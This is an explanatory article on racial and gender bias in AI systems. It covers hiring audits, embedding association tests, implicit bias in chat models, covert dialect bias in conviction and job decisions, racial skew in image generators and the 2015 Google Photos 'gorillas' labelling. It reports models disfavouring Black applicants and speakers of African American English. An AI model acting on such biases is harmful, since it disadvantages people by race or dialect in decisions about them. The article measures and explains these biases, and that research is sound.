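# Racial and Other Social Bias in AI Image Recognition and Resume Screening

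## What bias means here and how it is measured

Social bias is a difference in how a system describes, recognises or judges people that depends on their social group, such as race or gender. Software that labels photographs, matches faces or sorts job applications learns mostly from material people have produced, such as captions, web pages and old hiring records, which carries traces of their prejudices. Whether the software repeats those prejudices varies by system, because a face matcher and a resume screener learn from different material and make different kinds of errors. It also varies by year, because developers keep retraining their models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen language models the same hiring task. The one model from 2023 favoured White-sounding names, while the models from 2024 onwards showed no clear gap or favoured Black-sounding ones.

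### Three things called bias

Arguments about biased AI often go astray because people use the one word for different findings.

Some findings concern associations, the words or images that a model links to a group. A model that places "nurse" closer to women's names than to men's has such an association, even if no one uses the model to make decisions. Other findings concern unequal error rates, such as when a face recognition system confuses Black strangers with one another more often than it confuses White strangers. Still others concern unequal decisions about people who differ only in their group.

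A system can have any one of these without the others. For example, a resume screener might be built on a language model that links nursing with women, but reject applicants only if they have spent more than a year out of work. The model's association then has no effect on the screener's decisions. Two resumes that are identical except for the name, Emily or Greg, always get the same answer, so there are no unequal decisions. But suppose 100 women and 100 men apply who would all do the job well, and 30 of the women and 10 of the men have spent more than a year out of work. The screener wrongly rejects 30 percent of these women and 10 percent of these men.

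Suppose the employer replaces that rule with one that requires five years' experience and subtracts a year from every woman's total. A man and a woman with the same experience can now get different answers. Yet if the good women in this pool each have a year more experience than the good men, the error rates are equal. Passing one test is therefore weak evidence that a rule would pass the others.

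When bias means unequal decisions, the result depends heavily on which decision the researcher examines. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five language models versions of the same resumes with male or female cues. Every model gave the male versions higher salary estimates on average, but the recommended jobs tilted only slightly towards management.

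### How the systems learn

Training usually begins with pretraining. A language model repeatedly predicts the next word in a very large amount of text, and the training program compares each prediction with the real word and adjusts the model's internal numbers. This procedure does not separate facts about the world from prejudices common among writers, since both help to predict the next word. An image-text model learns in a similar way which captions belong to which pictures. It can then score how well any written label fits any picture, including labels nobody planned for.

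In post-training, which follows pretraining, developers show the model examples of good answers and reward the replies they prefer. This teaches it to follow instructions and behave as they want. Some papers call this stage alignment. A chat model is a language model that has been post-trained and answers requests. Pretraining and post-training can encourage different behavior, so the pretraining text alone is not enough to predict how the finished product will behave.

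Many systems output embeddings rather than text. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, text or image, and similar items have embeddings that are close together. For example, the embedding of "accountant" is close to that of "auditor" and far from that of "trombone". An employer can rank applicants by how close each resume's embedding is to that of the job advertisement.

Systems turn scores of this kind into decisions by using a threshold, the score above which they report a match, apply a label or advance a candidate. With a threshold of 0.70, an applicant whose name lowers their score from 0.90 to 0.88 still gets the interview, but one whose name lowers it from 0.71 to 0.69 does not. The same small bias in scores can therefore do a lot of damage or none, depending on how many people score near the threshold.

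### The correspondence audit

To detect unequal decisions, researchers need applicants who differ only in their group, and real applicants never do. Economists and sociologists get round this by inventing the applicants. A correspondence audit sends matched applications that differ only in a cue to group membership, usually the name, and compares the responses. The best-known American example comes from Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, who worked in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They proceeded as follows:

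1. They took resumes from job-search websites, removed the names and contact details, and replaced Boston schools and employers with Chicago ones (and the reverse), so that no resume belonged to a real person.
2. They picked first names that were much more common in one racial group than the other in Massachusetts birth records from 1974 to 1979. Then they asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race behind each name, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome that many people did not read as Black.
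3. For each newspaper advertisement they usually chose four suitable resumes, two stronger and two weaker. Chance decided which of the stronger and which of the weaker ones would carry a Black-sounding name.
4. They sent off the resumes, mostly by fax, and counted the voicemails and emails that invited an applicant to interview.

Because names were assigned to the resumes at random, those with White-sounding and Black-sounding names were equally good on average. A difference in employers' responses too large to be due to chance must therefore come from the names. Audits of language models use the same design, with the model in place of the employer.

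The usual summary is the callback gap, in percentage points:

callback gap = 100 × (share of White-named candidates advanced − share of Black-named candidates advanced)

A positive gap favours White-named candidates and a negative gap favours Black-named ones. Take 1,000 matched pairs, each made up of one White-named and one Black-named copy of the same resume, with these results:

| What happened to the pair | Number of pairs |
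|---|---|
| Both advanced | 200 |
| Neither advanced | 730 |
| Only the White-named candidate advanced | 45 |
| Only the Black-named candidate advanced | 25 |

The employer advanced 245 White-named candidates (24.5 percent) and 225 Black-named ones (22.5 percent), so the gap is 2.0 points. The 200 pairs in which both advanced add the same amount to each share and cancel out. The 730 pairs in which neither advanced add nothing to either. Only the 70 pairs with different answers matter, and the formula shrinks to

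callback gap = 100 × (b − c) / n

where b is the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate advanced, c the number in which only the Black-named candidate did, and n the number of all pairs.

The gap in percentage points can stay the same while the relative gap changes. Suppose the employer becomes more generous, and 100 pairs move from "neither" to "both". The shares rise to 34.5 and 32.5 percent and the gap stays at 2.0 points, but the relative advantage of White names falls from about 9 percent to about 6 percent. The gap can also be zero even when names matter quite a lot. If the 70 pairs had split 35 to 35, the name would have decided 70 outcomes and the gap would be zero.

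The pairs with different answers also determine how far to trust the result. Gao and colleagues use McNemar's test, a standard check that computes (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) and compares it with 3.84, the value that chance alone would exceed about one time in twenty. For 45 against 25, the figure is 5.2, which is above that threshold. For 145 against 125, the gap is still 2.0 points, but the figure is only 1.3, which is too low to support much of a conclusion.

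### What employers do

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 resumes to employers. Resumes with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for those with Black-sounding names. The gap was 3.2 percentage points, which means White-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks. An applicant with a White-sounding name needed to send about 10 resumes to get one callback, and an applicant with a Black-sounding name about 15. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimate that a White-sounding name increased callbacks as much as eight extra years of experience. Better credentials did not close the gap. A stronger resume raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for White-sounding names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black-sounding names.

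Most employers showed no difference in callbacks, largely because 83 percent of the advertisements produced no callback for anyone. About 8.4 percent favoured the White-named applicants and 3.5 percent the Black-named ones. Some of those differences are surely due to chance, so a single rejected resume is weak evidence about an employer.

In the largest recent American test, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies. They planned to send four pairs of applications for each job, with one White-sounding and one Black-sounding name in every pair. Employers contacted 25.1 percent of the White-named applicants and 23.0 percent of the Black-named ones within 30 days. The gap of 2.1 points is 9 percent of the Black contact rate, far below the 50 percent in the older study, partly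 because these employers contacted a much larger share of applicants overall.

Gao and colleagues cite a smaller gap for this experiment, 1.6 points, which they describe as the gap "within employers", meaning the gap that remains after comparing only applications for similar occupations at the same company. This is puzzling because every job received both kinds of name in near-equal numbers. The 2.1 points therefore already compare applicants to the same employer, and a further adjustment for employer should barely change the result. The main text of Kline and colleagues reports no average gap of 1.6 points, but it does give 1.6 points as one estimate of how widely the gap varies from company to company. That may be where the number comes from, though this is a guess. The larger figure seems the safer baseline. The choice matters because a language model with a gap of 2.1 points looks worse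 than human employers on the smaller figure and about the same on the larger.

Companies differed widely around this average. Kline and colleagues estimate that the fifth of firms with the largest gaps account for nearly half of the contacts that Black-named applicants lost. Gaps were smaller at companies that handled callbacks centrally. Many of the 108 companies ran their hiring websites on outside software, so this "human" baseline may already include some automated screening. However, the gap varied little from one software provider to another, which suggests that the programs were not the main source of the differences between firms.

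The type of job may also matter. In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) analysed 36,880 applications they had sent in 2016 and 2017 for fictitious new graduates. Black men faced a gap of 5.1 points in management jobs and 1.7 points in office and administrative support. The paper's explanation is that prejudice has more influence where employers judge "fit" from a resume than where they can check a test or a certificate. Bertrand and Mullainathan had found no significant variation across occupations, but they had about an eighth as many applications and could easily have missed it.

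Reviews of the field experiments mostly find that discrimination has not decreased over time. A 2017 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier ones) by Lincoln Quillian and colleagues found no change in discrimination against Black applicants in the United States between 1989 and 2015. White applicants received on average 36 percent more callbacks than Black applicants. *Incarceration history and ethnic bias in hiring perceptions* reports that, in the same analysis, White applicants received 24 percent more callbacks than Latino applicants. A later review of more than 140 studies in 30 countries, cited by Keita and colleagues, also found widespread discrimination with little change.

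The 9 percent figure for large companies is weak evidence that discrimination has declined. *Do black lives matter to employers?* describes an audit in Boston and Philadelphia in which, before the killing of George Floyd in 2020, employers responded to 24.5 percent of White applicants and 17.9 percent of Black ones. That 6.6-point gap is three times the percentage-point gap at the large companies, although the response rate for White applicants was almost the same. The jobs also differed, because the audit's invented applicants had backgrounds in policing, firefighting or code enforcement. It seems more likely that the audits sampled different employers than that prejudice fell by three quarters but not in Boston and Philadelphia.

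### What a name tells the reader

All of these experiments use names to stand for race, but names are an imperfect cue. Some employers will not notice the name, or will not read it as Black or White. Many Black Americans do not have distinctively Black names, and the results may not carry over to them. Keita and colleagues also cite evidence that names signal education, income and citizenship. An employer who rejects Lakisha's resume might be reacting to an assumed social class or, with other names, to an assumed country of origin.

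Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this concern. Among girls in Massachusetts birth records with names from their list, 92 percent of the White girls and 61 percent of the Black girls had mothers who had finished high school. If employers cared only about class, names associated with better-educated mothers should have drawn more callbacks within each race and sex. In all four groups, those names tended to draw slightly fewer callbacks, though none of the correlations was statistically significant. Kline and colleagues also could not detect differences in callbacks between first names of the same race and sex.

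These checks help, but they do not settle whether employers are responding to class. The Boston and Chicago experiment had only about 200 resumes for each female name and 70 for each male name, so it could have missed a modest class effect. The checks also cannot detect a class effect if employers associate all Black-sounding names equally with poverty, making no distinction between Kenya and Latonya. Other impressions may also matter. In *Perceived warmth and competence predict callback rates*, Gallo, Hausladen and colleagues (2024) pooled North American experiments and found that a group's perceived warmth and competence predict how often its members get a call. Strictly speaking, then, a callback gap measures the effect of a name. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge this in a footnote, explaining that they write of "racial differences" for ease of exposition.

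## How models learn human associations from text and pictures

Words that often appear close together help to predict each other. After "the patient thanked the", the next word is more likely to be "nurse" than "trombone", and a language model whose internal numbers reflect this makes fewer errors in pretraining. The same is true of words for groups of people. If web pages mention a group often in crime reports and seldom in wedding announcements, the group's name predicts "prison" better than "happy", and training strengthens that link. This can happen even if none of the writers expressed an opinion about the group.

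Word embeddings make learned associations easy to inspect. GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings from 2014, gives each word 300 numbers based on counts of its neighbours within a ten-word window. Two words with similar neighbours get similar numbers, even if they never appear in the same sentence. Neutral words pick up a good or bad tone in the same way. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) gives the examples of "cause", which tends to appear near words like "damage" and "illness", and "restore", which tends to appear near "peace" and "health".

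### The Word Embedding Association Test

Psychologists measure similar links in people with the Implicit Association Test, in which participants use two keys to sort words as fast as they can. Most people are quicker when flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairings are swapped. The difference in speed is the measure of association. Psychologists still argue over whether the test reveals private attitudes or just patterns people have absorbed from their surroundings.

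In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted this test to embeddings. Instead of reaction times they used the cosine between two embeddings, which is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. Each word w gets an association score:

s(w, A, B) = mean cosine(w, a) − mean cosine(w, b)

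Here a stands for each word in a set A, such as pleasant words, and b for each word in a set B, such as unpleasant ones. A positive score means that w is closer to the pleasant words. The test then compares two sets of names, X and Y:

effect size = (mean s over X − mean s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the names

The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. The effect size cannot exceed 2. An example with four names and invented numbers shows how it works:

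| Name | Mean cosine with pleasant words | Mean cosine with unpleasant words | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Greg | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Lakisha | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Jamal | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The scores for Emily and Greg average 0.08, and those for Lakisha and Jamal average 0.02, a difference of 0.06. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation of the four scores, 0.036, gives an effect size of about 1.7. To see whether chance could produce such a difference, the test regroups the names at random into two equal sets and counts how often the difference is at least as large. Four names allow only six groupings, so real tests use longer lists.

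Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on GloVe embeddings built from 840 billion words of web text. They took their word lists from earlier psychological studies and dropped some names that were too rare online. All of these results were statistically significant:

| Sets compared | Expected association | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | Flowers with pleasant words | 1.50 |
| White-sounding and Black-sounding names | White-sounding names with pleasant words | 1.41 |
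| Men's and women's names | Men's names with career, women's with family | 1.81 |
| Science and arts words | Science with male words, arts with female words | 1.24 |

They also tested the names that Bertrand and Mullainathan had put on their resumes. White-sounding names were again closer to pleasant words, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 on two different word lists. The paper's first draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), used closeness to pleasant words as a stand-in for an invitation to interview, which is a stretch. The result shows that the names closer to pleasant words in web text are also the ones American employers favour, which could happen because both reflect the same prejudice. It does not show that an employer, or a program that uses these embeddings, would reject anyone.

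The effect size is also easy to misread, because it compares two groups only with each other. In the invented example, Lakisha is closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, and Jamal is equally close to both. Neither name has a negative association, yet the effect size is close to the maximum. *ML-EAT* (2024) describes a similar real case: Caliskan and colleagues found an effect size of 1.21 for young people's names over old people's names, but both sets of names were closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones. The effect size also doesn't show how large the scores are. If every score in the table were ten times smaller, it would still be 1.7. Nor does GloVe's effect size of 1.41 show that the embeddings are more prejudiced than the human participants for whom psychologists found 1.17. The figure for people depends on how much reaction times vary, and the figure for embeddings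 depends on how much the names' scores vary.

### Whether an accurate association is a bias

Models' gender associations for occupations closely match the labour market. Caliskan and colleagues scored the names of 50 occupations by how much closer they were to female words than to male ones. These scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in each occupation in American statistics for 2015. For first names that both men and women use, the correlation with the share of women among people with each name was 0.84, although the name data came from the 1990 census.

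A model's associations can correlate highly with real statistics and still get the proportions wrong. If the embeddings exaggerated every difference twofold, so that a job with slightly more women than men looked heavily female, the correlation would still be 0.90. No statistic measures how pleasant people named Emily or Lakisha are, so the associations of names with pleasant words cannot be checked for accuracy.

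An accurate association can still be the wrong thing to use. Suppose 90 percent of nurses are women. This helps a translation program guess the sex of an unnamed nurse, but it does little to help a hospital judge whether a man with a nursing degree and ten years on a ward can do the job, because his resume is much better evidence. The percentage may also be partly a result of past discrimination, in which case a program that prefers women for nursing jobs helps keep it high.

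Caliskan and colleagues use "bias" for any prior information, "stereotyped" for biases from parts of human culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, and "prejudiced" for actions based on those stereotyped biases. The 2016 draft adds that only its harmful consequences distinguish prejudice from other learned regularities, so no algorithm could find and remove it without knowledge of the society concerned. Removing every regularity is not an option either, because language models depend on uneven patterns of co-occurrence for their basic abilities, as the review *AI biases as asymmetries* points out. An accurate association between women and nursing is still a social bias, since the system describes people differently depending on their group, but whether it does harm depends on the task.

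### Chat models that pass direct tests

Post-training seems to weaken some of these patterns without removing them. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 language models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models without post-training favoured the writer's own group and disparaged outsiders, but only some of the post-trained ones did.

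Researchers have also found traces of co-occurrence inside chat models. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) searched three small chat models for individual units that respond to race and ethnicity. In one model, a unit they linked to Asian identity promoted "China" and "Beijing", and another promoted surnames such as Huang and Wang. In all three models, some units linked to Native Americans promoted words such as "colonial". Reversing the effect of the selected units changed some biased predictions but left many in place, which suggests that the associations are spread widely through the models.

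Direct questions can miss these associations. GPT-4 did well on standard tests of open prejudice. When a question did not give enough information to tell which of two people, for example one Black and one White, had not worked hard, GPT-4 chose "not enough info" 98 percent of the time. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) suspected that such tests were too obvious. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, they gave GPT-4 and seven other chat models two less direct tasks, covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

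The association task presents a shuffled list of words and two labels, such as "girl" and "boy", and asks the model to write one label after each word. The score is

bias = share of set 1 with its stereotypical label + share of set 2 with its stereotypical label − 1

The score runs from −1 (every label goes against the stereotype) through 0 (no association) to 1 (every label fits the stereotype). In one answer, GPT-4 put "girl" after five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" after five of seven science subjects, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant words, for a score of 1.

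On average, the models gave stereotyped answers for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. The highest racial scores came from tests that used the word "black" alongside words for guilt, weapons and other bad things. Scores were lower for African and Arab names, and Asian and Hispanic names produced no clear bias. The lower scores for names suggest that some of the effect comes from the colour meaning of "black". English has phrases such as "black mood" and "black day" that have nothing to do with Black people, and a model that learns from English will link the word to gloom. The scores for African names are probably a better guide to what these models associate with Black people, though they were also above zero.

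In the decision task, the model wrote short profiles of two people and then assigned each of them one of two roles. For example, it chose which of two candidates, one Black and one White, should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial job, or whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings while the other led one on management. An unbiased model would follow the stereotype half the time. The eight models followed it significantly more often, and GPT-4 tended to recommend people with White-sounding names for the higher-status jobs. The effect was weaker than in the association task. The models refused to make about 20 percent of the decisions but never refused to label words.

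Newer models also give stereotyped answers in the association task, though some of them do so much less if they reason first. Apsel and Jones ran the task 50 times for each of 15 stereotypes, with and without "reasoning", in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The average scores were:

| Developer | Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
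| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning may not explain the whole drop in the OpenAI row, which compares two different models, but Claude Opus 4.1 is the same model in both columns. Reasoning did not reduce the associations of non-social words like "cause" and "restore". A plausible explanation is that the extra steps let a model apply what post-training taught it about stereotypes without changing its underlying associations. It is unclear why this would work for Claude and not for Gemini.

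*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports a similar test with medical themes. The average score was 0.38, and race had the highest average of the six categories, at 0.61. ChatGPT-4o scored 0.45, and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.22. Bai and colleagues had also found higher scores in larger models, so greater capability does not necessarily reduce stereotyping.

### Dialect as a cue to race

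In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested language models with tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. Their main experiments never mentioned race to the models. They paired 2,019 of these tweets with translations into Standard American English, so that "they be feelin too real" became "they feel too real". A second set contained unrelated tweets in the two dialects. They inserted each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy". Any difference between the model's responses to a tweet and to its translation must come from the dialect.

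Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-2 and two other early models linked most strongly to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Americans had chosen the same three words for Black people in surveys from 1933 and 1951. When the researchers named African Americans as a group instead of using the dialect, the models' descriptions were much more positive. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant", for the named group and only negative ones for the dialect.

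Then they asked for decisions:

- **Jobs.** The models tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious occupations, such as cook, soldier and guard, and speakers of Standard American English with jobs such as professor and economist. The link between dialect and job explained about 19 percent of the variation in prestige, which is a clear tilt but far from a strict sorting.
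- **Convictions.** In an imaginary trial with a single text by the defendant as the only evidence, the models preferred to convict 68.7 percent of the time if the text was in African American English and 62.1 percent if it was in Standard American English.
- **Sentences.** For a defendant who had committed first-degree murder, they preferred death to life in prison 27.7 percent of the time for African American English and 22.8 percent for Standard American English.

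Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and found that a general bias against dialects or mistakes could not adequately explain the results. Texts with more features of African American English also produced stronger stereotypes. But a dialect, like a name, can suggest class and education as well as race, so the experiments do not show that race alone causes the effect. The figures above combine the translated pairs with the unrelated tweets. Differences in topic could have contributed to the effect in the tweets, although the two sets gave broadly the same results.

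Post-training seems to have improved only what models say about African Americans as a named group, not what they say about the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues compared adjectives from GPT-3 and its successor GPT-3.5, whose training included human feedback, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The score for African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while the score for the dialect moved only from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be chance. The paper explains that developers filter out open racism and train against it, but do not include examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects alike. Some post-training may even make the bias against the dialect worse. According to research cited in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the programs that score replies during post-training often prefer White mainstream English, and African American English makes up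 only 0.007 to 0.18 percent of the documents in major training datasets.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, repeated the experiment on the 2,019 pairs with Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. The models again rated African American English worse, and the gap widened when they rated both versions of a tweet together. The gap widened less consistently in other versions of Llama. Additional training to score both versions equally narrowed the gap on some traits when the model rated one tweet at a time, but did not reliably do so in side-by-side comparisons.

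Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect in the prompt increased the bias, which they present as contrary to the earlier work. The two results may not conflict, because Hofmann and colleagues named a group of people, African Americans, while Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect. Post-training may well have taught the models to describe African Americans favorably but taught them nothing about the dialect. The replication's three main models all date from 2024, so it is weak evidence about the newest systems.

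### Image generators

An image generator learns from captioned pictures, so it links the word "lawyer" to the people who appear in pictures of lawyers. The prompt "a lawyer" doesn't specify a face, and the most typical face is the most likely to match. Favoring that face can exaggerate a real imbalance. About 5 percent of American lawyers are Black, but a generator that always drew the typical lawyer would never draw a Black one. Similar links between words and appearance influence which labels an image-text model gives to photographs of real people.

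Developers can also overcorrect. In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate images of people after it had depicted Nazi-era German soldiers as Black and Asian. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense.

Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, tested three newer generators with prompts that gave an occupation, a place or a surname, such as "a person from Baltimore". They requested 100 portraits for each of 150 prompts, had another AI model sort the faces by apparent race, and compared the results with the US census. Their measure of distance is

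distance = ½ × sum over racial groups of |share among the portraits − share in the census|

Flux Schnell and Google's Imagen 4 Fast both had an average distance of 0.31, which means that 31 of every 100 portraits would have to change racial category to match the census. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo averaged 0.45.

All three generators drew too few Black people, but their other errors differed. Imagen 4 Fast drew too many White people, and it never reached the real Black share for any prompt where that share was above 5 percent. Stable Diffusion drew too few White people and too many Asian people for prompts such as "a CEO". It also gave the Black people it drew much darker skin on average than the other two did. These results suggest that the generators do not all copy the same White default. The figures for Hispanic people are uncertain because the sorting model and the human checkers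 often disagreed about them. Mucher and colleagues do not claim that the census is the right target, and a school might reasonably want its pupils to see a larger share of Black lawyers in pictures than there is in reality.

### Whether associations predict decisions

Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4's score in the association task predicted its choice in the decision task. They checked this because earlier research, which they cite, had found little correlation between bias in a model's embeddings and bias in its behaviour. The result also bears on a common objection to these word tests, that labelling a list of words is unlike hiring a person. Each extra point of association score multiplied the odds of a stereotypical decision by 2.68. If a model with a score of 0 made such a decision half the time, a model with a score of 1 would make it about 73 percent of the time. Scores from OpenAI's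 embeddings predicted the decisions less well.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so its own labels were in the text when it made the decision, and language models tend to continue in the manner of the text so far. The decisions also closely resembled the word lists. In one, the model decided which of two preschoolers, one Black and one White, should draw "painful" and which "joyful". The bias shrank when Bai and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about one person at a time. GPT-4 then agreed 91 percent of the time that a female student should study science, and 100 percent that she should study humanities. So even if the association carries over, a tool that ranks applicants against each other may be more affected than one that scores each resume separately.

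Medicine is a useful test of the objection because doctors in the United States treat Black patients' pain less than White patients' pain, and a model could have learned this from text. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 models the same cases but changed the patient's race and sex, either stating them directly or implying them only through the name. In their larger study, none of 1,386 comparisons showed a difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Differences in the pain ratings were reliably smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids is weaker, because the smaller of their two studies could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. In an earlier study with some of the same cases, GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients differently by race and gender, so models can learn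 this bias from text, even though the newer models did not show it.

In hiring, too, an association can coexist with decisions that lean the opposite way. Gao and colleagues found no clear gap, or a gap in favour of Black-sounding names, in models from 2024 onwards. Models from the same years still associate "black" with unpleasant words when they answer without reasoning.

The results may be mixed because the prompts contained different amounts of other evidence. In the imaginary trials the model saw only one tweet, and in the workshop question it had to match two similar people to two roles. The pain cases included a medical history, vital signs and a description of the patient's behaviour, which left less room for a stereotype to affect the answer. No experiment here varied the amount of evidence directly, so this is only a guess. If it is right, the risk in hiring is greatest when applications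 contain little information or candidates are nearly equal. A high association score is a good reason to test a hiring tool on real resumes, but it is poor evidence of which applicants the tool will favour.

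## Labelling people in photographs: the 2015 Google Photos error and later tests

Photo apps label pictures automatically so that people can search for "beach" or "birthday" without writing captions. Most wrong labels are harmless, as when a Google Photos user found her dogs filed under horses in May 2015. A month later, the app labelled two Black people with a word that racists have long used as an insult.

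### The 2015 error

Google released the app in May 2015. On the evening of June 28, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old programmer in Brooklyn, noticed that it had started sorting his pictures into albums. He described the results in WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015). The app had recognised his brother's graduation, but it had filed concert photographs of Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, under "Gorillas".

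Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter. The other albums in it, such as "airplanes" and "skyscrapers", looked correctly labelled, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. About two hours later Yonatan Zunger, the chief architect of Google's social products, asked for permission to examine the data in Alciné's account. "This is 100% Not OK," Zunger wrote. The Telegraph's *Google Photos labels black people as 'gorillas'* (2015) reports that Google removed the "gorilla" tag from the app after a couple of failed attempts to tweak the algorithm. On the Monday Zunger was still removing the word from search results. A Google spokesperson said the company was "appalled and genuinely sorry".

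Accounts differ about who was in the album's photographs. Metz (2021), in *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?*, describes more than 80 photographs that Alciné had taken of a friend. According to the reports from 2015, including Alciné's own account to WNYC, both of them were in the pictures. This version is probably more accurate because it dates from much closer to the event. If the figure of 80 is right, the app made the same error repeatedly on similar pictures.

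According to FOX61's *Google rushes to fix software that tagged African Americans as gorillas* (2015), Zunger called the error "ordinary machine learning trouble" and said that the software used to tag people of all races as dogs. He also said that the history of racism made this case particularly bad. Tagging White people as lemurs, he wrote in a tweet that appears in PetaPixel's *Google Apologizes After Photos App Autotags Black People as ‘Gorillas’* (2015), "wouldn't have been a big deal". This may all be true, but it leaves out how often each group was affected, and an error with an ordinary technical cause can still fall mostly on one race. The photo service Flickr had a similar problem that spring, labelling both Black and White people "ape" and "animal", but this doesn't show that the error was equally common for both groups.

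### How a classifier turns scores into labels

The classifiers in photo apps of that period used a fixed list of labels. Developers collect example pictures for each label, and training adjusts the model until pictures of gorillas tend to score high for "gorilla" and pictures of people score high for "person". The model then scores a new photograph for every label. *Improved Multi-Class Cost-Sensitive Boosting via Estimation of the Minimum-Risk Class* (2016) sets out the simplest rule, which is to output the label with the highest score. This rule always produces a label, even for a picture unlike anything in training. Other systems attach every label whose score is above a threshold, so one picture can be labelled both "people" and "animal".

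A shortage of dark-skinned faces in the training photographs can make these scores unreliable. Suppose a million training photographs of people include 10,000 of people with dark skin. A model could get all 10,000 wrong and still be right on 99 percent of the photographs, so training may do little to correct those errors. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) reported that two former Google employees blamed the 2015 error on too few photographs of Black people in the training collection. They also said the company had not asked enough employees to try the feature before its release.

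Adding pictures of Black people to the training data helps only if they are added under the right label. Metz describes the experience of Deborah Raji, who worked in 2017 at Clarifai, a company that was building a filter for pornography. Clarifai trained the filter on pictures from pornographic websites and innocent pictures from stock photo services, and White people dominated only the innocent set. To use invented numbers, if each set has 10,000 pictures, and Black people appear in 2,000 of the pornographic ones and 200 of the innocent ones, then 91 percent of the training pictures with Black people are pornographic. Dark skin then helps the filter predict that a picture is pornographic. Adding more pornographic pictures of Black people would make this worse, so the remedy is to add innocent ones.

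Software can also fail to find the face. Zunger tweeted that in some of the photographs Google had not recognised "that there was a face there at all", and he mentioned trouble with obscured faces, skin tones and lighting. A face detector is usually separate from the general image classifier. If the detector finds a face, the app can rule out animal labels, but if it misses the face, the app relies on the classifier alone. Zunger's tweet would make sense if Google Photos had such a safeguard in 2015, but that it did is a guess. Other companies' products had trouble with faces too. HP's face-tracking webcams could not detect some people with dark skin, and a Nikon camera displayed blink warnings when photographing Asian subjects.

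The third weakness is that ordinary training counts every mistake as equally bad. Calling a spaniel a terrier adds as much to the total error as calling a person a gorilla. Developers can instead give each mistake its own cost and choose the label with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost of label k = sum over y of P(y) × c(y, k)

Here P(y) is the model's probability that the picture shows y, and c(y, k) is the penalty for answering k when the picture shows y, which is zero for correct answers. For example, the model might give a photograph a probability of 0.55 for "gorilla" and 0.45 for "person". If both mistakes have a penalty of 1, the expected penalty is 0.45 for answering "gorilla" and 0.55 for answering "person", so the app answers "gorilla". If the penalty for calling a person a gorilla is 1,000, the expected penalties are 450 and 0.55, and the app answers "person". It would then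 answer "gorilla" only if the probability of a person were below about one in a thousand. Most clear pictures of gorillas would probably still be labelled correctly.

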